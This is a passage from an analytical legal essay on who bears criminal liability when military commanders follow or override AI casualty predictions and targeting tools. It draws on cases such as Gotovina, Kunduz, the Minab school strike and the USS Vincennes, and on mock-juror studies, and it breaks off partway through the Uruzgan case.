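The trial judges therefore paid most attention to where the shells had landed. They assumed the gunners had aimed at a military target if a shell fell within 200 metres of one, and treated every shell that fell farther away as evidence of an unlawful attack. In April 2011 they convicted Gotovina and sentenced him to 24 years in prison.

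None of the evidence supported a margin of 200 metres. Voudouri's *ICTY, The Prosecutor v. Gotovina and Markač* reprints the passages of the appeal judgment that compare the witnesses' estimates. One expert put the error of similar guns at 18 to 60 metres at a range of 14.5 kilometres. But where the judges had established the distance, the Croatian guns were 3.5 to 12.5 kilometres farther away than that. Another witness gave 70 to 75 metres for one type of gun. A third thought 400 metres was acceptable for a first shot.

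Doubling the margin from 200 to 400 metres quadruples the area around each target in which an impact looks like an accidental miss. Gotovina's lawyers argued that with a 400-metre margin, only 13 of the impacts would still count against him.

In November 2012 all five appeal judges agreed that the 200-metre standard had no basis in the evidence. According to the ICTY's *Appeals Judgement Summary for Ante Gotovina and Mladen Markač* (2012), a majority of three also held that the gunners might have been firing at moving military vehicles in Knin. These three judges found that without the analysis of impacts, the remaining evidence could not prove the attacks were unlawful. The majority acquitted Gotovina and his co-defendant, the police commander Mladen Markač.

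Judge Carmel Agius dissented, asking how gunners accurate enough to hit a moving police car could miss fixed targets by hundreds of metres. The other dissenter, Judge Fausto Pocar, objected that the majority had dismissed more than 200 pages of findings in three paragraphs, according to the SENSE Centar. The dissenters have a point, since the trial judges also had the order, eyewitnesses and the minutes of a planning meeting. But the court was unanimous on the margin itself.

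The judges required any margin of error to be based on evidence about these guns in these conditions, but they did not rule out using one. A prosecutor who relies on a casualty prediction should likewise expect to have to show how the model reached its figure of 90 deaths and how accurate it is for that kind of building and weapon.

The trial judges also found that shelling places where the Krajina Serb leader Milan Martić might have been was disproportionate. The majority on appeal gave this finding little weight, because Martić was a lawful target and the trial judges had not concretely assessed the military advantage or established what damage the shells did. A logged prediction would have helped the judges assess the expected civilian harm, but they would still have needed to assess the military advantage of killing Martić.

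### The Kunduz airstrike

On 3 September 2009, insurgents in northern Afghanistan hijacked two fuel tankers, which got stuck on a sandbank about seven kilometres from a German base. The insurgents brought in villagers to siphon off the fuel. The base commander, Colonel Georg Klein, watched aircraft video of the tankers and many people, but could not tell who the people were. An informant said repeatedly that only insurgents were there.

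Two American jets bombed the tankers on Klein's order at 1:49 the next morning. The dead included two brothers aged eight and twelve. Nobody has established the full death toll. Germany later paid $5,000 each to the families of 91 dead and to 11 injured people. But its federal prosecutors thought about 50 people had probably been killed or injured, most of them Taliban.

The prosecutors closed the case in April 2010 without charging Klein. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Hanan v. Germany* (2021) gives their reasons. The prosecutors applied a German law on disproportionate attacks that also covers conflicts with insurgents. They read it as applying only if Klein had expected the civilian harm with certainty, and they believed his statement that he had expected none. It was the middle of the night, the nearest village was at least 850 metres away, the informant had been reliable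 a few days earlier, and Klein had arranged at least seven calls to check with him.

The prosecutors also rejected a charge of murder under ordinary criminal law, because they considered the strike lawful under IHL. They wrote that even if Klein should have expected several dozen civilian deaths, those deaths would not have been out of all proportion to the strike's military value. That is a very permissive view of a strike on two tankers and a group of fighters, but it shows how much harm a prosecutor may think is needed before a strike becomes criminal.

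Two of Klein's decisions resemble the choice between options A and B. The pilots suggested flying low over the tankers to scatter the crowd, but he refused. The prosecutors accepted his refusal because a warning could have defeated the aim of killing the fighters. But when the pilots recommended heavier bombs, Klein chose the smallest available, with delayed fuzes that reduced the area affected. The prosecutors took this as evidence that he had not ignored less harmful means.

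Klein had also declared that his troops were in contact with the enemy, which was untrue but the only way to get the jets. The prosecutors held that breaking NATO's rules of engagement did not affect whether the strike was lawful under IHL. The same reasoning would apply to evading a required sign-off on a high casualty estimate.

The boys' father, Abdul Hanan, challenged the decision not to prosecute, complaining that prosecutors had not questioned eyewitnesses or military experts. Germany's Constitutional Court answered in 2015 that more witnesses to the bombing would have changed nothing, because nobody disputed that many civilians had died and the question was whether Klein had known they would. In February 2021 the European Court of Human Rights held that Germany had a duty to investigate, but found unanimously that it had not violated the right to life because its investigation had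 been adequate. The court did not decide whether the strike was legal, as Verfassungsblog (2021) points out.

A casualty prediction would have made the case harder to close. If a program had counted the people on the sandbank and predicted forty civilian deaths, the prosecutors would have had to ask why Klein believed the informant instead. He might have had a good answer, since the informant claimed to know who the people were, and a program counting figures in a dark video would not have identified them. But the prosecutors would have needed to test that answer, and experts on the program would have been obvious witnesses.

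### Four commanders, one prediction

In a variation on the rocket launcher example, the launcher has run out of rockets and the enemy has little hope of getting more. Option A would still kill 4 people. Option B would bring down an apartment block and kill 90, which is clearly excessive for such a small advantage. The war is between two states, the prediction is correct, and the commander chooses B.

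The first commander disbelieves the prediction for a good reason, a scout's recent report that the apartment block was empty. This commander does not know that the attack will kill anyone, and so commits no crime. Partial doubt may not be enough, however. A commander who thinks the model always doubles the true figure still expects 45 deaths, which may also be clearly excessive.

The second commander sees the figure and ignores it. If this commander sincerely assumes that computers exaggerate and that the building must be nearly empty, the prosecutor cannot prove knowledge, even though the attack breaches IHL. But a court might well refuse to believe that the commander expected hardly any deaths after reading "90" and having no reason to doubt it. Dereliction of duty is much easier to prove, and manslaughter may be too.

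The third commander never sees the prediction, because a staff officer left it in an unopened file. There is no war crime unless the commander had the required knowledge from another source, and the staff officer may be more to blame. If the commander had told the staff not to pass on any figure above 30, that order would suggest that the commander suspected what the figures would show. But suspicion falls short of knowledge, and the Rome Statute has no express rule on deliberate ignorance.

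The fourth commander believes that 90 people will die and does not care. This is the clearest case for a conviction, and the log would be valuable evidence. The main obstacle is the footnote that requires the commander to have judged the harm clearly excessive. A court that read the footnote literally might have to acquit a commander who was too indifferent to make any judgment, so courts have a good reason not to read it literally.

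In the original example, where the launcher is important and B would kill 9 people, none of the four commanders would be guilty of launching a disproportionate attack. Even the indifferent one would only have breached the duty to take precautions, and if any court tried that breach, it would be a national or military one.

### Should more people be liable?

Scharf and Bazzy think the law lets too many people escape responsibility when AI contributes to an unlawful attack. Their main examples are Lavender and Gospel, AI systems that Israeli forces have used in Gaza to identify suspected militants and propose targets. According to reports they cite, analysts often spent about twenty seconds on each of Lavender's suggestions, mostly checking that the person was male, although up to a tenth of the suggestions were wrong. An analyst who trusted a wrong suggestion did not know the target was a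 civilian. The commander who approved the twenty-second check and the engineer who built the system were even less directly involved in the decision.

One proposed solution is strict liability, which would convict people without proof of a guilty state of mind. Scharf and Bazzy reject it for such serious crimes and want judges to adapt two existing doctrines instead. Under the first, commanders would have to supervise software as a "digital subordinate", and would be liable if they should have known that it would lead to unlawful attacks. Developers, operators and the officials who buy the software could also count as commanders. Under the second, people who knowingly contribute to a system with known or foreseeable risks could be accessories to the crimes of a "digital co-perpetrator".

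The second idea draws on the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese rebel leader. The ICC convicted him as an accessory in 2014 for supplying weapons and other support to fighters who attacked the village of Bogoro. Scharf and Bazzy argue that a person who provides a dangerous targeting system makes a similar contribution, and that their approach needs no new treaty. They are right about the incentives, because under present law a commander who learns nothing about a system's faults is safer from prosecution than one who studies them.

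But both doctrines depend on somebody else having committed a crime. Scharf and Bazzy accept that software has no agency or intent, so it cannot commit one. The attackers in Katanga's case were people who acted intentionally. If an analyst, an officer and a pilot all honestly believe a program's wrong suggestion, there may be no criminal whom anyone supervised or assisted. The provision used against Katanga also requires a group acting with a common purpose, and a program does not share a purpose with its users.

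The proposal also weakens the fault requirement that Scharf and Bazzy defend against strict liability. A "should have known" standard would let a court convict people of a war crime for negligence when the treaty requires knowledge. Scharf and Bazzy describe how judges in Cambodia refused to apply a doctrine that made members of a group liable for crimes they had not intended but could have foreseen. Judges would probably resist this proposal too.

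One of Scharf and Bazzy's examples is close to an override. In late 2023 Israeli forces used an AI tool that analysed intercepted calls to estimate where Ibrahim Biari, a senior Hamas commander, was hiding. Officers approved the strike despite warnings within the military that it would require destroying several apartment buildings. It killed Biari and more than 125 civilians. Scharf and Bazzy present this as a case of relying on AI, but the software only estimated where Biari was, and people decided to accept the destruction. Existing rules cover that decision. The hard question is whether the deaths were clearly excessive compared with the advantage of killing Biari, and calling the software a subordinate does not help answer it.

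The proposal would be even less useful when a commander rejects a model's advice, because the commander is not acting through the software. An offence of failing to take feasible precautions would fit much better. Corn explains that, depending on how the law defined the crime, the prosecutor would have to prove either that the commander knew a precaution was feasible and omitted it, or that the commander omitted it through recklessness or gross negligence. A log showing that the commander read about option A, had no doubts about it and chose B anyway would be direct evidence of the offence. Scharf and Bazzy doubt that states would agree to new treaty rules in the present political climate, but a national parliament could create such an offence for its own forces.

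## Is it safer for a commander to follow the model?

Accepting the model's prediction gives a commander only partial legal protection. A commander who approves the software's output without considering other available information may still breach the duty to take precautions. Accepting the prediction can look safer because a commander who overrides it may later have to explain why.

### What the law expects of a commander who follows

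Commanders who strike from a distance depend on intelligence services for most of what they know about a target, and software now prepares much of that material. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026), Natali Gbele, a doctoral researcher in international law, argues that the duty to verify targets still requires commanders to assess how reliable the information is. The committee that reviewed the Grdelica bridge attack similarly wrote that commanders must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating information about targets.

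Gbele extends the duty to software. If a program filters the intelligence, somebody has to check the program's accuracy, not just approve the result. This is sound as a duty on the armed force, but a commander cannot test a targeting program the night before an attack. It makes more sense for the force to test the program and tell commanders where it fails, and for the commander to check how old the data are, whether a second source agrees and whether the system has flagged a problem.

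Article 52 of Additional Protocol I also requires an attacker who is unsure whether a school, home or place of worship has a military use to presume that it does not. The United States used to deny that this presumption was customary law, but since July 2023 it has instructed commanders in its Law of War Manual to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military targets.

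The presumption helps only if somebody has doubts. An analyst who reads "naval facility" in an official database may never consider that the site could be a school, so the protection depends on people asking how old the entry is.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. A UN Human Rights Council fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported 168 dead.

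The physical evidence points to the United States, although President Donald Trump blamed Iran. Munitions experts found that fragments from the site were consistent with Tomahawk cruise missiles, and Just Security, a law and policy website, notes that no other country in the war is known to operate them. Several news organisations have also reported that a preliminary US military inquiry found American forces likely responsible.

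The school stood next to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been part of it. By 2026 the school had its own walls and entrance, but the Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplied the target data, still listed the building as military. An intelligence analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 and written a note about them. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder, the note went unseen because it was not shared across the military's computer systems.

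The strongest evidence of carelessness came in July, when CNN reported that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date. Two of its sources said the commanders did so for "expediency" as they rushed to have targets ready for the start of the war. The warnings were part of the Pentagon's software for preparing targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

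It is less clear how much the targeting software contributed. According to EconoTimes's summary of an October Bloomberg report, people involved in the internal review said that military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guards site, that the Maven Smart System then recommended it as a target for the first day, and that some staff at US Central Command trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, gave his personal view that a human made the final decision.

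Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* had a different emphasis in March, reporting that people working from old data could easily have taken the whole area for a military site unless they compared new satellite photographs with old ones. CNN's later report weakens that excuse, because a warning that the data are old is a reason to look at new photographs. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting, told The Intercept (2026) that the imagery and initial intelligence given to a targeting officer are "just the start" of the work.

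The accounts mostly fit together. People failed to update a database, software passed the error on, and other people approved the target despite a warning. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, law professor Crootof (2026) faults the whole process of choosing targets and points out that the Pentagon had hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm and later eliminated the positions. Bloomberg likewise reported that civilian-harm specialists did not assess the school before the strike, and linked this to staff cuts.

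The official findings might settle much of this, but *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November. The public therefore does not know who approved the target, what that person saw on the screen or how long the review took.

The mistake at Minab was about what the building was, and no public report describes an estimate of the civilians who would die, so this is not a case of a commander following a casualty prediction. It does show that "follow the machine" can be ambiguous advice. If the reports are right, the same set of tools produced a recommendation to strike, which the commanders accepted, and a warning about the data behind it, which they overrode.

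### Who could be to blame for Minab

The UN mission found that the school was the intended point of impact, so neither a stray missile nor an attack on the compound next door explains the damage. The mission saw "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. According to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, a UN statement described the crime as launching indiscriminate attacks, but EconoTimes quotes the mission as naming a different crime, directing an attack against a civilian object. The White House and the State Department rejected the report.

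In *AI, international law, and the Minab test*, Perez (2026), a researcher in public law, expects no convictions for the US missile strike on a school. Perez thinks that US forces broke the duty to verify targets, since journalists quickly identified the building as a school and a basic check would have done the same. But the ICC does not treat that failure as a war crime, and attackers who honestly mistook the school for something else lacked the intent to hit a civilian building, even if they aimed at it on purpose. The United States would still be responsible as a state.

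The reported warnings make the actions of whoever bypassed them harder to defend. A commander who knows that the target data are years old and approves the strike anyway has knowingly taken a risk, which is closer to recklessness than to an honest mistake. It is unsettled whether recklessness is enough to convict. Perez suggests that deliberately using a system with known flaws might one day count as indirect intent. For now, a charge of dereliction of duty looks more realistic, and US authorities would have to bring it.

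The law does not excuse a commander just because they followed a tool. Following it may still be safer in practice if the people who judge commanders are harder on those who overrode it.

### What mock jurors think of doctors who reject advice

The closest experiments are about medicine, where a doctor may accept or reject a computer's recommendation and a patient may then sue.

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment with a representative sample of 2,000 American adults. Each read one of four versions of a story in which an AI system recommended either standard or non-standard care to a doctor, who either accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every version, and participants judged whether the doctor should be liable.

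Participants judged doctors more favorably when they accepted the system's advice to give standard care than when they rejected it. Doctors who rejected advice to give non-standard care, and gave standard care instead, got no similar protection. Participants seem to have cared both whether the treatment was standard and whether the doctor had followed the computer. They judged doctors most harshly for rejecting the computer's advice and giving non-standard treatment.

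*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (NEJM AI, 2025) tested a situation closer to a dismissed warning. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to imagine themselves as jurors in a patient's lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Some participants read that the radiologist had worked without AI. Others read that an AI system had also missed the problem, or that it had found the problem and the radiologist had disagreed.

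The table shows the percentage of participants who sided with the patient.

| What participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3 | 65.2 |
| AI also missed it | 50.0 | 63.5 |
| AI found it, radiologist did not | 72.9 | 78.7 |
| AI also missed it, and participants learned how often it misses things | 34.0 | 56.4 |
| AI found it, and participants learned how often it raises false alarms | 48.8 | 73.1 |

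Disagreeing with a correct AI raised the share who sided against the radiologist by about 17 percentage points in the first story and 14 in the second, compared with having no AI. Agreeing with a mistaken AI gave little protection, since the differences from the "no AI" rows are small enough to be chance. The results are therefore stronger evidence that overriding the AI hurts the radiologist than that following it helps.

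In the brain-bleed story, the share of participants siding with the patient over the radiologist fell from 72.9 to 48.8 percent once they learned how often the system raised false alarms. In the cancer story, the share fell by less than six points, which could be chance. A defendant who can show that the tool is often wrong may have a much better defense for ignoring it, but the benefit isn't guaranteed.

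### How far the medical results apply to war

The penalty for dismissing a correct warning probably carries over from medicine to combat. When people learn that a system found the danger, they can easily imagine that the patient, or the family next to the target, would have survived if someone had heeded the warning. The reported warnings about Iranian target data invite the same thought.

The size of the penalty may differ for commanders, because different people would judge them. Military investigators and prosecutors know that software produces false alarms and that commanders work under pressure, and they may sympathise with a fellow officer. Participants in the medical study were members of the public who read a short story. In the proportionality experiment by Statman and colleagues, a suggested figure influenced members of the public but apparently not the officers.

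The legal question is also different. A patient who sues a doctor has to show carelessness, which is similar to proving dereliction of duty. But a prosecutor who charges a commander with launching a disproportionate attack must prove knowledge. On that charge, accepting the model's prediction can be riskier for the commander than overriding it. If the model predicts that the only available attack on a broken truck will kill 90 civilians, and the commander believes the figure and attacks anyway, the prediction is evidence of guilt even though the commander never overrode it.

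In medicine, the doctor and the computer also assess the same thing, such as whether a scan shows a bleed. A casualty model estimates only part of what a commander has to consider. A commander can accept its estimate of 9 deaths and still choose that option because the safer one would probably miss the launcher. Jurors might think the commander ignored the computer, when the decision depended on the chance of hitting the launcher, which the model did not estimate.

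All the patients in these stories came to harm, so the experiments cannot show how people judge an override that ends well. In war, such a case may never reach an investigator. Separate research on hindsight addresses how much knowing about a bad outcome distorts judgment.

Researchers could test this directly by giving military lawyers and investigators two versions of the same strike. The information, the commander's reasons and the deaths would be the same in both, but the commander would follow the prediction in one and override it in the other.

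### The incentive to follow

Suppose that scouts and local commanders often know things the model does not, such as which building the neighbours use as a shelter. In the cases where a commander is inclined to override, following the model ends badly for civilians 20 percent of the time, and overriding it ends badly 15 percent of the time. Superiors punish a tenth of the commanders whose attacks ended badly after they followed the model, but half of those whose attacks ended badly after an override. These figures are invented. For 1,000 decisions of each kind, they give:

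| | Follow | Override |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that end badly | 200 | 150 |
| Share of those commanders punished | 10% | 50% |
| Commanders punished | 20 | 75 |

A commander who overrides the model has a 7.5 percent chance of punishment, compared with 2 percent for one who follows it. Overriding is almost four times as risky for the commander, even though it prevents 50 bad outcomes in every 1,000 attacks. A commander worried about their career or prison therefore has a reason to follow the model, which is worse for civilians.

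The result depends on how much harsher the punishment for overriding is. With these outcomes, overriding becomes the riskier choice for the commander once the share punished is more than a third higher than for following:

0.20 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 1.33

The gap in the example is five to one, but the gaps in the radiology study were much smaller. Participants sided with the patient 1.46 times as often when the radiologist had rejected correct AI advice as when the AI had also missed the brain bleed, and 1.24 times as often in the cancer story. If superiors punished a tenth of the followers and applied those ratios to the overriders, the chance of punishment would be about 2.2 percent or 1.9 percent for overriding and 2 percent for following, so the incentive to follow the model would almost disappear.

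These ratios come from verdicts in hypothetical lawsuits rather than military punishments, so they prove little about real commanders. They do suggest that the problem could be serious or trivial, depending on a number nobody has measured. Commanders' beliefs about the risk may matter more than the actual risk, because few of them will ever see statistics on who was punished.

Reducing the punishment for overrides would not solve the problem either. If a commander overrode the model out of habit and 30 percent of those attacks ended badly, fear of punishment would protect civilians. Superiors should instead apply the same test to following the model and to overriding it, asking what the commander knew, what they could have checked in the time available and whether their reasons were good. A commander who follows a model after ignoring a warning about its data should expect the same questions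 as one who overrides the model.

### Automation bias in military units

Fear of blame is one reason to follow a machine, but people may also trust it too much. This automation bias can affect even someone who has never thought about a court martial.

Military accidents provide some evidence. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The system had classified the jet as an enemy missile, and the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They trusted the system partly because of their training. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later reported that the system worked largely automatically and that the army had trained operators to trust its software.

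Crootof's main example is less convincing. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Crootof names automation bias as a primary cause, because the ship's combat system displayed the airliner with the symbol for a fighter jet and the crew accepted it despite contrary data. But the Navy's investigation found that the same system had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship. On that point they would have done better to trust the system. The crew expected an attack and seem to have interpreted the information to fit, which is confirmation bias.

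Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and gave some of them advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI tended slightly to distrust it. Those who knew a little were more prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were not soldiers and no lives depended on their answers, but the result suggests that short training courses may give officers just enough knowledge to trust a system too much.

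The evidence for Minab is Bloomberg's report that some Central Command staff placed too much confidence in Maven. Bloomberg's anonymous sources were describing colleagues after a disaster and may have been protecting themselves. Overconfidence is also hard to tell apart from haste, because a person with no time to check a recommendation may approve it without trusting it. US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, a research organisation, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" amount of time to review each target.

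### Operators left to carry the blame

When a shared decision goes wrong, the last person involved is an obvious one to accuse. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but here a person takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

*Bad, Mad, and Cooked* (Devitt, 2022) applies the idea to civilian deaths. Some soldiers who harm civilians are "bad" and commit crimes, and others are "mad", meaning they are not in a mental state to be responsible. Devitt is most concerned with good soldiers whom the armed forces "cook" by putting them in an impossible position. An operator may have formal authority to reject a recommendation but lack the time, information or training to do it well. If civilians die, the operator may be blamed and may suffer lasting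 guilt for a decision that other people had largely made in advance.

Devitt wants armed forces to treat the risk of operators being unfairly blamed as a workplace hazard and look for it before deployment. Investigators and designers would go through a targeting decision with operators, asking them at each step what they understood, what they could change and whether they felt responsible. The argument is based on case studies and earlier research on human error, so it explains how operators could be unfairly blamed but does not show how often this happens.

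The Minab strike is a good test of Devitt's account. The New York Times reported that the internal inquiry called the strike a "human error", and Völkerrechtsblog objects that this overlooks how software shaped the information people received. Devitt's account would fit well if an analyst with a queue of hundreds of sites approved the school in seconds. It would fit much less well if senior commanders, who had the authority to slow the process down, knew about the warnings and bypassed them to save time. In that case, blaming "the system" would protect the commanders who ran it.

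How much control a person has also matters for an override. A commander who can choose the bomb, ask for fresh data and postpone the attack has real control and should answer for the choice, while an operator who sees only a "confirm" button and a countdown has very little control.

### Writing down the reasons

Dunlap advised commanders who override the computer to record their reasons at the time. This is still good advice, because a note written before the outcome is known cannot be an excuse invented afterwards. The radiology study offers some further support. In one of its two stories, participants were more lenient when they learned about the system's false alarms. A commander who notes that the model overestimated deaths in its last ten predictions for the district gives reviewers similar information.

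A useful note must let a stranger reconstruct the choice. In the rocket launcher example, it might read:

> 14:02. The model predicts 4 deaths for A and 9 for B. Its population data is from 06:00. At 13:55 a scout saw about 40 people enter the building beside A's aimpoint. We have seen no sign of people near B beyond the estimate. The launcher is preparing to fire, so there is no time to wait. I am using B and will stop if the 40 move towards it.

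This takes about half a minute to say aloud. It gives the figures the commander saw, the age of the data, the new fact and its source, the reason for not waiting, and what would change the decision. An investigator can check nearly all of it against radio traffic and video. An entry that read "Commander's judgment, military necessity" would be useless because it would fit any attack. The software should save its own version number, inputs and warnings automatically so the commander doesn't have to copy them.

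The note can also be used against the commander who wrote it. A commander who writes "A would work equally well, but I prefer B" has supplied evidence of a breach. This risk doesn't justify avoiding notes, but some commanders will think it does, and their lawyers may advise them to write as little as possible.

If rockets will land on a friendly position in ten seconds, the commander has no time to write down reasons and should act first. A few words spoken on a recorded radio channel, such as "people at A, using B", preserve the main reason. The commander can add a fuller account within hours, marked with the time of writing so that nobody mistakes it for a record made before the attack. A reviewer should give this later account less weight than an earlier one, but should not treat the lack of an earlier note as proof that the commander had no reason.

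Lack of time is a poor excuse for not properly checking planned targets. If a proper check and a short note take ten minutes per target, 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 people. The first day of strikes in Iran followed weeks of preparation, so a large military could make time for this.

The main objection is that the rule will produce self-serving paperwork. Officers will learn which phrases satisfy investigators, and staff will paste them into every file, making careless decisions look careful. This will certainly happen to some extent, and without outside support a note shows only what the commander wanted others to think. Investigators can check a note by looking for identical wording across many attacks, comparing the stated reasons with the sensor record and questioning the people named as sources. After the Kunduz airstrike, for example, the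 calls to the informant supported Colonel Klein's account of what he had believed.

Another danger is that forces will require a written reason only when a commander overrides the model. Following it would then be less work as well as less risky, so tired officers would follow it more often. A better rule would require a reason whenever a commander rejects a prediction, dismisses a warning or relies on data older than a set limit, whatever the commander then decides. Under that rule, somebody preparing the Minab strike would have had to explain why old intelligence was acceptable. Having to write "expediency" might have made that person stop, or at least given a superior something to question.

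Armed forces also need to read the notes on overrides when nothing has gone wrong. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is about "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". A force that compares the reasons for its overrides with what happened on the ground can learn when its commanders' judgement is more accurate than the model's predictions.

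## What do unmanned systems record, and how have investigators used it?

Investigators who doubt a commander's written reasons can check them against recordings. A drone sends live video to its crew and often to analysts on another continent, and the systems they use may record what they say, type and click. A complete file for a strike on the rocket launcher might contain six kinds of record.

| Record | What investigators can learn | What it leaves open |
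|---|---|---|
| Daylight and infrared video | Who and what was in view | Who was indoors or outside the frame |
| Sensor data, such as radar tracks and the direction of the camera | Where things were and how they moved | How the crew understood the data |
| Operators' chat and voice | What people told each other | What they noticed but did not report |
| The model's outputs, version and inputs | What it predicted, and from which data | Whether anybody relied on it |
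| Copies of each screen | What a person could have seen | Whether that person looked |
| Time stamps | The order of events | The true order, if the clocks disagree |

Small clock errors can reverse the apparent order of events. Suppose the chat log contains a warning about children at 14:02:50, and the video shows the missile leaving at 14:03:00. The commander seems to have had ten seconds to cancel the launch. But if the video clock was 20 seconds fast, the missile left at 14:02:40, ten seconds before the warning.

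### What goes missing

Real files are rarely this complete. *“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) examined the US military's own assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties from air strikes in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. Hathaway is a law professor, and Khan is a journalist who sued the Pentagon to get the records.

The assessments relied almost entirely on video, which often lasted only seconds or minutes. Smoke hid the site in some recordings, and the cameras could not film people inside buildings or under market stall covers. Crews filmed to find out whether the weapon had hit its target, and nobody was routinely assigned to look for injured civilians.

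Reviewers sometimes had no video, or only part of it. After a 2015 strike on two homes in Mosul killed four civilians, an equipment error left reviewers without footage. After a 2017 strike in the Syrian town of al-Bab, the assessing officer found neither footage nor chat logs and recommended closing the case. Another officer, reviewing a February 2017 strike in Mosul, first received a few seconds of video that showed no casualties. The officer kept asking for the rest and eventually got it, and it showed civilians caught in the blast. The officer wrote that without it there would have been "insufficient evidence" to accept the claim.

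The written logs had errors too. The coordinates recorded for one strike in Mosul were more than eight kilometres from the building described in the assessment, and those for a strike near Raqqa were off by more than 100 kilometres. Such errors matter because, for more than half of the claims it found not credible, the military's reason was that it had no record of a strike in the area.

How long a recording survives depends on the unit, the system and whether anyone orders it kept. The US-led coalition's procedures required units to keep evidence that might support a casualty claim, but the officer who had sought the Mosul video still recommended that they follow this rule. Complaints can also arrive late. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, reported a January 2017 strike in Mosul to the coalition almost six months afterwards. By then, a force that deleted its video after 90 days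 would have had no footage of the strike to check.

### Who can see the recordings

The force that made a recording usually controls it. Wells (2025), in *Battlefield Evidence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Warfare*, explains that militaries classify almost everything they collect and can generally refuse to share it with prosecutors. If the material came from an ally, they normally need that ally's consent to share it. Soldiers also tend to document material less carefully than police officers do, and a court may reject it if the record of who handled it has gaps. Wells expects drones and military AI to produce more potential evidence, but also to make armed forces more reluctant to share it.

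The public sees even less. After a 2017 strike at al-Jinah in Syria, a US general briefed an invited group of reporters on the investigation, but Airwars later complained that Central Command had released neither the report nor a transcript of the briefing. Secrecy can also harm an accused commander, because video that would support the defence may be classified.

The best-documented cases are therefore mostly ones that became scandals, and they are not a representative sample of all strikes. They do show how differently reviewers can respond when a recording contradicts what people believed.

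| Case | Time available | What the recordings showed | What those involved believed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USS *Vincennes*, 1988 | Under four minutes | An airliner climbing | A fighter was descending to attack | Pentagon cleared the crew |
| Uruzgan, 2010 | About four hours | Analysts reporting possible children | An enemy convoy was approaching | Six officers reprimanded or admonished |
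| Kabul, 2021 | Eight hours for the car, minutes for the courtyard | A child two minutes before launch | A car was about to attack the airport | No discipline |
| Caribbean boat, 2025 | About 40 minutes before the second strike | Two survivors on the wreckage | Disputed | White House defended the second strike |

### The *Vincennes*: correct data and a confused crew

The *Vincennes* was a crewed cruiser, but its computers recorded the kind of data that unmanned systems now record. On 3 July 1988, the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off and headed towards it. Captain Will Rogers decided to fire less than four minutes after first hearing of the aircraft as a possible threat.

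The radar, command and weapons computers on the *Vincennes* recorded their data on magnetic tape, according to Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*. Investigators learned from the tapes that the crew had wrongly reported that the aircraft was descending. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Tragedy Without Blame* pointed out that another American ship had the same information and interpreted it correctly. It said that officers on the *Vincennes* had "inexplicably and repeatedly" misread their screens.

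*The Fog of War*, a later account by historians at the US Navy's Naval History and Heritage Command, offers an explanation for at least one of the reports. The *Vincennes* had been tracking the airliner as number 4474. Its computer then changed the airliner's number to 4131, which the nearby frigate USS *Sides* was using for it, and gave 4474 to an American jet. When Rogers asked about 4474, the crew correctly replied that it was descending, but that number now referred to the jet.

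This may not explain every mistaken report. But a reviewer who compared only the altitude data with the crew's words would have found a simple blunder. To understand how a competent sailor could have made it, the reviewer would also have needed to know which track number Rogers had asked about and which aircraft had that number at the time. Even complete sensor data can therefore make people look more careless than they were.

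The captain of the *Sides*, David Carlson, judged that the aircraft was civilian, but he assumed that the *Vincennes* had better information and did not pass his assessment on to Rogers.

The reviewers did not punish the crew for the contradiction. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* quotes Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, as saying that Rogers "never received the clear evidence" he thought he needed to rule out an attack. The official file, Fogarty (1988), *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*, includes a covering memorandum directing Central Command to withdraw an administrative censure.

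### Uruzgan: what the drone crew said

A transcript was the most damaging evidence in the Uruzgan case. On 21 February 2010, a Predator crew in Nevada followed three vehicles through southern Afghanistan for about four hours. The crew suspected that the vehicles were carrying fighters to attack American special forces several kilometres away, but the passengers were civilians.

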